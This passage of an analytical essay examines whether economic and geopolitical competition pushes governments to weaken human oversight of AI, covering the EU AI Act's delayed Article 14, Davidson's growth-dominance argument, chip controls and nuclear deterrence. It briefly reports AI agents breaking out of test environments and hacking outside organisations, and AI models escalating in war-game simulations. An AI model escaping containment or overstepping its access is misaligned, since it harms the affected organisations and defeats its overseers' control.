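The same dataset contains 136 provisions on testing and verifying AI. Only four cover testing whether people can stop or override a system, or whether it resists being shut down. Three are in a framework from the Australian state of New South Wales and one is in Indian guidelines. The study did not count oversight duties like those in Article 14, so it cannot show how far that rule has spread. Still, governments seem less interested in testing for human control than in testing for safety in general.

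*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and its relations with America, finds that few countries have imitated the EU's AI Act. Peru has two AI laws that resemble the Act, though analysts doubt that anyone will enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill died in January 2025. Anda Bologa of CEPA adds that Switzerland decided to adjust its existing laws, while Norway is incorporating the Act. Norway belongs to the single market without being an EU member, so its incorporation of the Act is weak evidence of voluntary imitation.

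Some scholars see more influence. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds that the Act is having an effect similar to the GDPR's in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and reports concerns that European rules may not suit poorer countries well. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, thinks the Brussels effect describes the Act's influence abroad less well than experimentalist governance, in which regulators try different rules and revise them as they learn from one another.

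It is too early to settle the question, because the high-risk rules are not yet in use anywhere. With each postponement, other governments go another year without evidence that mandatory oversight works or costs little.

### The Draghi report

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Less than six weeks later Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. It found that the EU's output was a little over 15% below America's in 2002 and 30% below in 2023. Draghi blamed the widening gap largely on slow productivity growth, above all in digital technology, and proposed €750–800 billion of extra investment a year.

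The American economy had grown less than one percentage point a year faster than the EU's, a smaller gap than the roughly 1.3 points that troubled Soviet leaders. More than half of America's lead came from faster population growth, which increases a country's influence without making its people richer. Draghi still called the challenge "existential". He meant that, even without an invasion, the EU would lose its reason for being if it could no longer give its people prosperity, freedom, peace and fairness.

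Most of Draghi's proposals concerned investment, energy, defence and a more unified market, but he also criticised the burden of digital regulation. In September 2025 he asked the EU to pause the high-risk stage of the AI Act until it better understood the drawbacks. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July.

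There is little evidence that oversight rules caused Europe's slow growth. The gap with the United States had been widening for two decades before the Act existed. According to a Carnegie Endowment paper, the real obstacles are too little funding, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. The Commission estimated that its whole digital simplification package, which included the AI changes, would save up to €5 billion by 2029. That is about 0.03% of one year's EU output, far too little to affect the EU's position against the United States.

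### Companies and people that can leave

A state can also lose tax revenue and knowledge when companies, savings and skilled workers leave. Governments may relax their rules to keep them or win them back, and nuclear weapons do not reduce this pressure.

According to Draghi's report, 40 of the 147 European start-ups that grew to be worth over a billion dollars between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. They left before the AI Act existed, and Draghi mainly blamed a shortage of venture capital and the difficulty of expanding across 27 national markets. Another 2024 report, by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta, estimated that about €300 billion of European household savings flowed abroad each year.

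Bologa warns that capital and talent may move to more permissive countries if Europe alone has strict rules, but presents this as a risk rather than a measured trend. The risk depends largely on what the rules cover. A hiring tool must comply with Article 14 if an employer uses it in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so moving to California would not exempt the developer. Moving would still make sense if investors or skilled colleagues are easier to find there, or if the company no longer wants European customers.

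People also move for reasons unrelated to technology. After the Trump administration cut research funding in 2025, the Commission offered €500 million to attract scientists to Europe. A government that kept humans in control could lose some workers to higher salaries elsewhere and gain others who preferred living under it, but nobody has measured which group would be larger.

### Pressure from Washington and fear of war

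American pressure was more direct. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations hurt American companies. In July the EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States. In November the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act. Five days later the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the EU could get lower steel tariffs if it changed its digital rules. The Commission insisted that those rules were not negotiable.

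A tariff threat of this kind is attempted inducement, but its power came partly from Europe's military weakness. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended the July deal as a matter of security and Ukraine as well as trade. European governments needed American weapons and intelligence against Russia, so they had reason to avoid a quarrel over tariffs. Fear of Russia's army thus made them more open to American economic demands, which makes it harder to claim that conquest played no part.

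Fear of falling behind militarily seems to have had little direct effect on Article 14, the oversight rule. The Act already exempts military systems, so European armies could adopt AI as quickly as they liked without a change to the rule.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments missed a first deadline in April 2026 because they disagreed about products already covered by safety law. They reached an agreement in May. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives 27 July as the date the changes took effect, six days before the main rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply.

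The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the official reasons. The technical standards that explain to companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check compliance. The recitals describe the resulting burden as heavier than expected and state the aim of simplifying the rules without lowering protection. They also mention competitiveness, in a passage on standards, but not tariffs, departing companies or military rivals.

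| Subject | 2024 Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of Article 14 | adopted | unchanged |
| Oversight in areas such as hiring and policing | from 2 August 2026 | from 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight in products such as lifts and toys | from 2 August 2027 | from 2 August 2028 |
| Products whose own safety law protects people equally well | Article 14 applies in full | the Commission may limit it |
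| Machinery | Act applies directly | matching rules in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | employers must try to ensure a sufficient level | employers must support its development |
| Sexual images of real people without their consent | no specific ban | ban from 2 December 2026 |

The EU therefore kept the oversight rule's wording but delayed its application and narrowed its coverage somewhat. The changes for products and machinery may not weaken oversight much, since the Commission must preserve an equivalent level of protection. How well it does so will depend on detailed rules it has yet to write.

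Some effects of the delay will be permanent. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model. The delay gave companies up to 16 more months to release systems that may never have to meet Article 14, although AI products change so often that many will probably lose this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A government could therefore use an older system for several more years without the oversight that Article 14 requires.

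Another of the Commission's November 2025 proposals affects human review more directly. The GDPR restricts important decisions about people made by machines alone. The proposal would let companies rely on such decisions when a contract requires them, even if a human could make them.

The late standards were a real problem and could explain the delay even if the EU had no fear of decline. But the EU could instead have finished the standards and enforced the rules lightly at first. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, connected the stalled rollout with lobbying by companies and member states, and with American and Chinese plans to lead in AI. Both explanations could be right, since a government that fears falling behind has more reason to treat missing standards as grounds for delay.

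### Enforcement against AI developers

The EU has meanwhile become stricter with the companies that build the most capable models. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine them since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also expanded the powers of the Commission's AI Office, which can now enter company premises and demand explanations when it investigates certain products that a company builds on its own models.

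The Commission soon had a reason to use its powers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two American companies broke out of their test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a Dublin summit that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

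Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The companies could be fined up to 3% of their yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing, but officials could argue that the companies had failed to assess their risks properly.

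These cases are evidence against the idea that competitive pressure has made the EU give up on human control, although they do not involve Article 14 and concern companies' control over their own models rather than governments' control over their decisions. Investigating two leading American developers risks retaliation from Washington and might lead them to delay releasing products in Europe, so a Commission concerned only with growth would probably not have investigated them.

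### Norm-setting and decline

The EU's record supports two opposite expectations about human control. A large market can encourage human control by making oversight a condition of doing business there. If enough companies and governments adopt the same condition, states and companies that delegate decisions to AI gain less from it because they lose customers. But a bloc that fears decline may weaken its own rules even if nobody threatens to conquer it, and other countries then have less reason to copy those rules.

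So far there is little evidence that the first expectation holds for human control. Other governments borrowed the high-risk category more readily than binding duties, and companies can easily use human reviewers only in Europe. The second expectation has somewhat more support, since the EU postponed its oversight rule during a campaign about competitiveness. But it kept the rule's wording, set fixed new dates and added enforcement powers. If the EU postpones the rule again before December 2027, when the standards should be ready, missing standards will be a much less convincing explanation.

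Economic decline also directly weakens the EU's ability to set norms. The EU's share of world output has fallen from about a quarter in 2008 to about 18% now, partly because the euro has lost value against the dollar. A market attracts foreign companies less as its share of their sales shrinks, whereas a country can keep its vote at the IMF long after its share of the world economy has fallen. The online lender in the earlier example would leave Europe if Europe made up only 10% of its sales and it could not offer a separate version there. If AI widened differences in growth, the EU might have to choose between enforcing its rules on fewer companies and relaxing them to keep more.

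Fear of falling behind led the EU to delay Article 14, its human oversight rule, before anyone knew whether oversight was a disadvantage. The article has never applied, so nobody has measured whether it slows companies down, prevents expensive mistakes or does both.

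## Whether a country leading in AI could outgrow the rest

The growth gaps discussed so far, real or hypothetical, were at most six percentage points a year. Some researchers expect AI to produce much larger ones. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up with more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Other states would then keep their borders but have almost no influence. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

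### Growth that speeds up with size

The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI and robots that can do all the work humans do. A country that gets richer today can buy more machines, but it cannot quickly get more workers. With AGI, it could spend its output on more AI workers, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would then accelerate. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

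Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's initial output, t is time in years, and k is a constant. A country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. If k is 0.02 and two countries start with outputs of 1.5 and 1, their initial growth rates are 3% and 2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's share if both grew at the same steady rate |
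|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 69% | 60% |
| 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 86% | 60% |
| 33 | 150 | 2.9 | 98% | 60% |

The follower grows along the same path as the leader, always about 17 years behind. This delay puts it at little disadvantage while growth is slow, but at a great one once the leader's output multiplies tenfold in three years. In Davidson's example, a country that is 50% larger than another is 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If output eventually doubled every two years, that 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large as the follower.

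Soon after year 33, the equation gives the leader infinite output. A shortage of energy, materials or something else would slow growth before then, and how far the leader pulled ahead would depend on when that happened. If growth stopped accelerating in year 20 and both countries then grew at the same rate, the leader's share would stay at 69%, not far above where it began. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

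Another problem with the equation is that large economies do not generally grow faster than small ones today. India's economy, for example, is much smaller than America's but grows faster. Countries draw on one another's goods and ideas, so their own size limits their growth much less than the equation implies.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all the other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large, and by the same equation, they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country must produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

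Davidson thinks the United States or China could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If America's output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would produce 72% of the total, and China would reach two-thirds in the same way. But Britain's rise took four centuries, in which it conquered a large part of the world, so it is a poor example of growth without aggression. An alliance would be quicker, since by his figures the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output.

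No country makes everything it needs, however. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and a country cut off from them would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a leader could break off trade and still outgrow the rest. If every country lost two-thirds of its output, each would keep the same share of world output. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to break off trade to get better terms.

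The harm from the break would depend on how fast the economy was growing. An economy that doubled every year would recover from a loss of two-thirds in about 19 months, while one that grew at 5% a year would need more than 22 years. The reply therefore works only if very fast growth has already begun. It also assumes that all countries would lose equally, but a country without chipmaking machines might lose more than the country that makes them.

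### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of its performance rising with computing power. Companies that sell access to a model also let customers train their own models on its answers.

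AI labour is worth most in combination with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete fiercely to sell advice to foreign manufacturers. German manufacturers, for example, would use it to build robots in Germany, where the German government could tax them. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. If it did not, wide use of AI would again matter more than invention, as in Ding's account of earlier technologies.

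A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would thus have to accept being poorer for a while to keep others further behind. Davidson imagines two kinds of leader that might do this. A small group might seize power in a coup and use obedient AI to run the economy for its own ends. Or an American-led alliance might deny advanced AI to authoritarian countries, as a Chinese-led one might to its rivals.

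Some of Davidson's readers thought this overstated how much copying would help the followers. They argued that people reverse-engineer products at human speed. If the leader's research ran at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month delay would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and any copy would be obsolete before it was finished. Davidson answered that the followers would also have capable AI, which would speed up copying. He added that firms such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits in return for their help. The readers' objection is stronger the further other countries' AI lags behind the leader's.

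An alliance that outgrew the world would also set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal members left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Davidson thinks that a common ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop any part of the country from breaking away. The second answer holds only if the government can control its richest companies. Davidson thinks it unlikely but plausible that one company could outgrow the world by itself. Starting with $1 trillion of factories and robots, the company would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the $400 trillion held by everyone else. Davidson expected physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI, though he later came to think faster doubling more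 plausible.

### Claims on space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have far more energy than any country has today. Davidson thinks this matters mainly because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reached 90% of world output through better technology. Once there was little left to invent, the others would catch up. But if the leader had already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, the others would have too little energy to catch up, even with the same technology. Being first might even let a country claim a larger share of the energy than its share of world output, though Davidson leaves that open.

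The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space but is less clear about energy and materials. A nuclear deterrent would do little to help a state that the leader shut out of space, because hardly any government would risk its cities over a distant solar collector. Such a state could be safe at home and still fail Assadi's test, since it would have given up its say in what happens later.

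### Growth and adoption so far

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will separate rich countries from poor ones as the Industrial Revolution did. It collects estimates of how much AI will add to output. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years in the United States. Goldman Sachs expects 7% worldwide, and a paper from the Bank for International Settlements gives a figure as high as 45% for the United States. Spread over the decade, these come to less than 0.2, about 0.7 and almost 4 percentage points of extra growth a year.

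Only growth at the highest estimate would open a gap as wide as the one in the worked model, and only if the other country gained nothing from AI. All three estimates assume that AI replaces some human work but not all of it. The Council cites a 2001 estimate by Robin Hanson of 45% growth *a year* for AI that could do every job, but it excludes that case from its analysis.

AI investment raised American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, according to the Council. That figure counts spending on things like data centres, not productivity gains from using them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI had not really begun to show.

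The White House paper also reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% between late 2022 and late 2025, against 1.1% for the G7. But the partnership began only in December 2025, so it cannot have caused this growth. Shares of world output also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and most of the fall in the EU's share came before chatbots were widely used.

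AI development is concentrated in a few countries, but AI use is not. In a survey covering a tenth to a fifth of the world's large AI computing clusters, the United States had 74% of the capacity in May 2025, but it accounted for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT that November. By one estimate, middle-income countries accounted for half of all AI use in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1%. Microsoft ranked the United States 24th in the share of people who used generative AI in late 2025, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Among more than 5,000 European firms that the European Central Bank surveyed around then, 27% did not use AI and only 7% used it heavily.

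So far, the clearest gap in AI use is between the poorest countries and everyone else. This is closer to the first Great Divergence than to Davidson's scenario, in which the leading country outgrows even its rich rivals.

### Chip export controls and the gap between models

Export controls on chips come closest to the deliberate effort Davidson has in mind. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Since November 2026 it has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The controls affect Chinese developers widely because they train almost all their models on American hardware.

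China has not fallen far behind the United States in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first part of 2026. A country that develops no AI of its own can therefore get a recent model for the price of running it.

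Other measures make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% in October. These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because the last few points on a test can take a long time to gain. They are also a poor guide to economic value, since a slightly more reliable model may be able to do whole jobs that the other cannot.

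The Chinese start-up Moonshot gave a more detailed comparison when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, publishing results for 35 tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot chose the tests, so the selection probably favors K3.

The gap between American and Chinese AI may now widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a lag of up to nine months caused by export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders, so holding back one or two of the Chinese developers would not hold back the country.

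If two countries follow the same path and one is seven months ahead, how much that lead matters depends on how fast output is growing.

| Time for output to double | Leader's output relative to follower's | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| about 23 years (3% growth) | 1.02 times | 50.4% |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 3 months | 5 times | 83% |
| 1 month | 128 times | 99% |

A country seven months behind in AI models may be much further behind in factories, or even ahead, so the table is only a rough guide. If output doubled once a year, the pace Davidson expected for physical capital soon after AGI, a seven-month lead would give the leader only three-fifths of the two countries' combined output. To leave its rival with almost none of that output, the leader would need much faster growth or a much longer lead than any the United States has had since 2023.

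### Delegation and supervised use

Premise 1 of the competitive-displacement argument holds only if the advantage comes from delegating to AI and not from using AI that officials still supervise, but the evidence on growth and adoption does not separate the two. Most studies of AI and productivity compare workers who have an AI assistant with workers who do not. Caixin Global, citing the AI Index, reports gains of 14% to 50%, and a government that reviews everything its AI produces could also make gains of this sort. The firms in the European Central Bank's survey also used AI mainly to support existing processes.

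Even the more dramatic scenarios do not require delegation. In Davidson's scenarios, the coup leaders and the allied governments give orders to AI and can change those orders. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make weapons much cheaper because one engineer could direct AI agents that do the work of many. The engineer would still supervise the agents, though perhaps not very closely.

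Delegating work to AI without checking it could become an advantage in its own right if checking took up most of the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official needs ten hours to assess a planning application, an AI system needs a few seconds, and checking its work takes one hour. An office that checks every application works ten times as fast as before. Better models cannot raise that figure unless they make checking quicker, while an office without checks is limited only by the speed of its computers. If the official checked only one application in ten, the office would work about 100 times as fast as before. Supervised use therefore captures large gains at first, but the speed lost to supervision grows as AI improves.

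The same slowdown matters much more if growth accelerates. Take two countries of equal size in Davidson's equation, and suppose that human review lowers k by a tenth in one of them, from 0.02 to 0.018. After 40 years, the country without review has 58% of their combined output, and after 49 years it has 86%. If the two countries instead grew steadily at 2% and 1.8%, the one without review would have only about 52% after 49 years. A slowdown too small to notice in an ordinary economy could therefore decide the outcome in an accelerating one. But review would have to slow the whole economy to have this effect, and a rule that officials must review the government's own decisions would not apply to most private uses of AI.

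Nobody seems to have measured the cost of human review to a whole economy, but an Australian case gives a rough idea of its effect in one agency. Until 2016, staff at the welfare agency investigated mismatches between people's reported income and their tax records. An automated system, later known as Robodebt, then took over most of this work, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. The system assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly, which is often false for casual workers. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people before it abandoned the scheme, and it had to refund what it had collected and pay compensation.

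Removing review made the office about 50 times as fast and left the government worse off. But the software was much cruder than modern AI, and a sound method might have kept most of the speed. The government also adopted the system to save money, not to keep up with a rival.

Losses can come faster in markets. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and a competitor soon bought the firm. Other firms kept trading by machine, with automatic limits on losses, so human review is not the only possible safeguard.

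A mistake in a military crisis may be impossible to undo. The Irregular Warfare Center describes simulations in which all three AI models tested escalated under pressure and none ever withdrew or accommodated the other side. Human players of war games often escalate too, and a simulation has no real victims, so it is hard to know how much worse the models would be than generals.

AI's growing reliability may make human review less effective. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI agents still failed about one in three attempts on structured tests in 2025, and models have improved a lot since. As routine errors disappear, officials will get less practice at correcting them and may become worse at catching the rare, large failures that justify review.

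### How lost influence could lead back to elimination

A state with nuclear weapons can safely lose influence only as long as its deterrent works. Davidson left deterrence out of his original argument and later accepted that this was an oversight. He added that the economic lead he describes would probably bring a technological lead large enough to overcome a deterrent at some point. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether deterrence would survive the AI race between the United States and China. If it does, winning the race would not give either country control over the other.

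Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will end deterrence. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to be almost certain of disabling an entire arsenal at once, with a plan it could never test, while the defender kept changing its forces. Leaders might hold back even if they believed in the plan, as American leaders did when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Very fast progress worries them more, because one side's AI might improve before the other could adapt. This could be especially dangerous if the improvement were in software the other side could not see.

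Pimpale thinks that cost, more than physics, has kept deterrents safe, because defenders have usually been able to add to their forces more cheaply than attackers could counter the additions. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, with most of the benefit going to a country with a large lead in AI. If an attacker now has to spend $10 to offset each $1 that the defender spends, a tenfold saving for the attacker would make the costs equal, and the richer side could then win by spending more. In the worked model, State A has 81% of the two states' output after 50 years, so it could match State B's spending by devoting less than a quarter as large a share of its output.

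Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold saving would be hard to reach. Production and materials made up 31% to 51% of spending at the two rocket launch companies whose accounts he examined. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, those costs would remain, and total spending would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects production and components to become much cheaper too, since their prices include a lot of engineering and paperwork. This is possible, but less certain than the rest of his forecast.

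Nuclear states are already reacting to such fears. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. The upgrades may preserve their protection, but they cost money and can make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy gives the example of a government that lets lower-ranking officers launch weapons because it fears losing contact with them. A government with the same fear might let machines make some of those decisions, so concern for its deterrent could lead it to delegate even where economic rivalry had not.

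*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a deterrent mostly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state can improve its own AI in the meantime. It predicts that China will remain protected because China has its own AI industry. Russia has a far larger arsenal but little AI, and the essay predicts that richer states will eventually outgrow and outlast Russia, as it argues the United States outgrew and outlasted the Soviet Union. The comparison is loose, since the Soviet Union's relative decline was small and North Korea has survived a far larger one.

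The essay also describes a slower route, in which a much stronger state demands a series of concessions, each too small to justify a nuclear war, until the weaker state has little left to defend. The stronger state would not need a way to defeat the weaker state's nuclear deterrent, but it could not know which demand would provoke a nuclear response.

The essay ranks China and Russia differently because of their access to advanced AI, not their willingness to delegate to it. A state that used good AI under human control would therefore be grouped with China, unless supervision slowed its military research so much that it could no longer keep its weapons safe.
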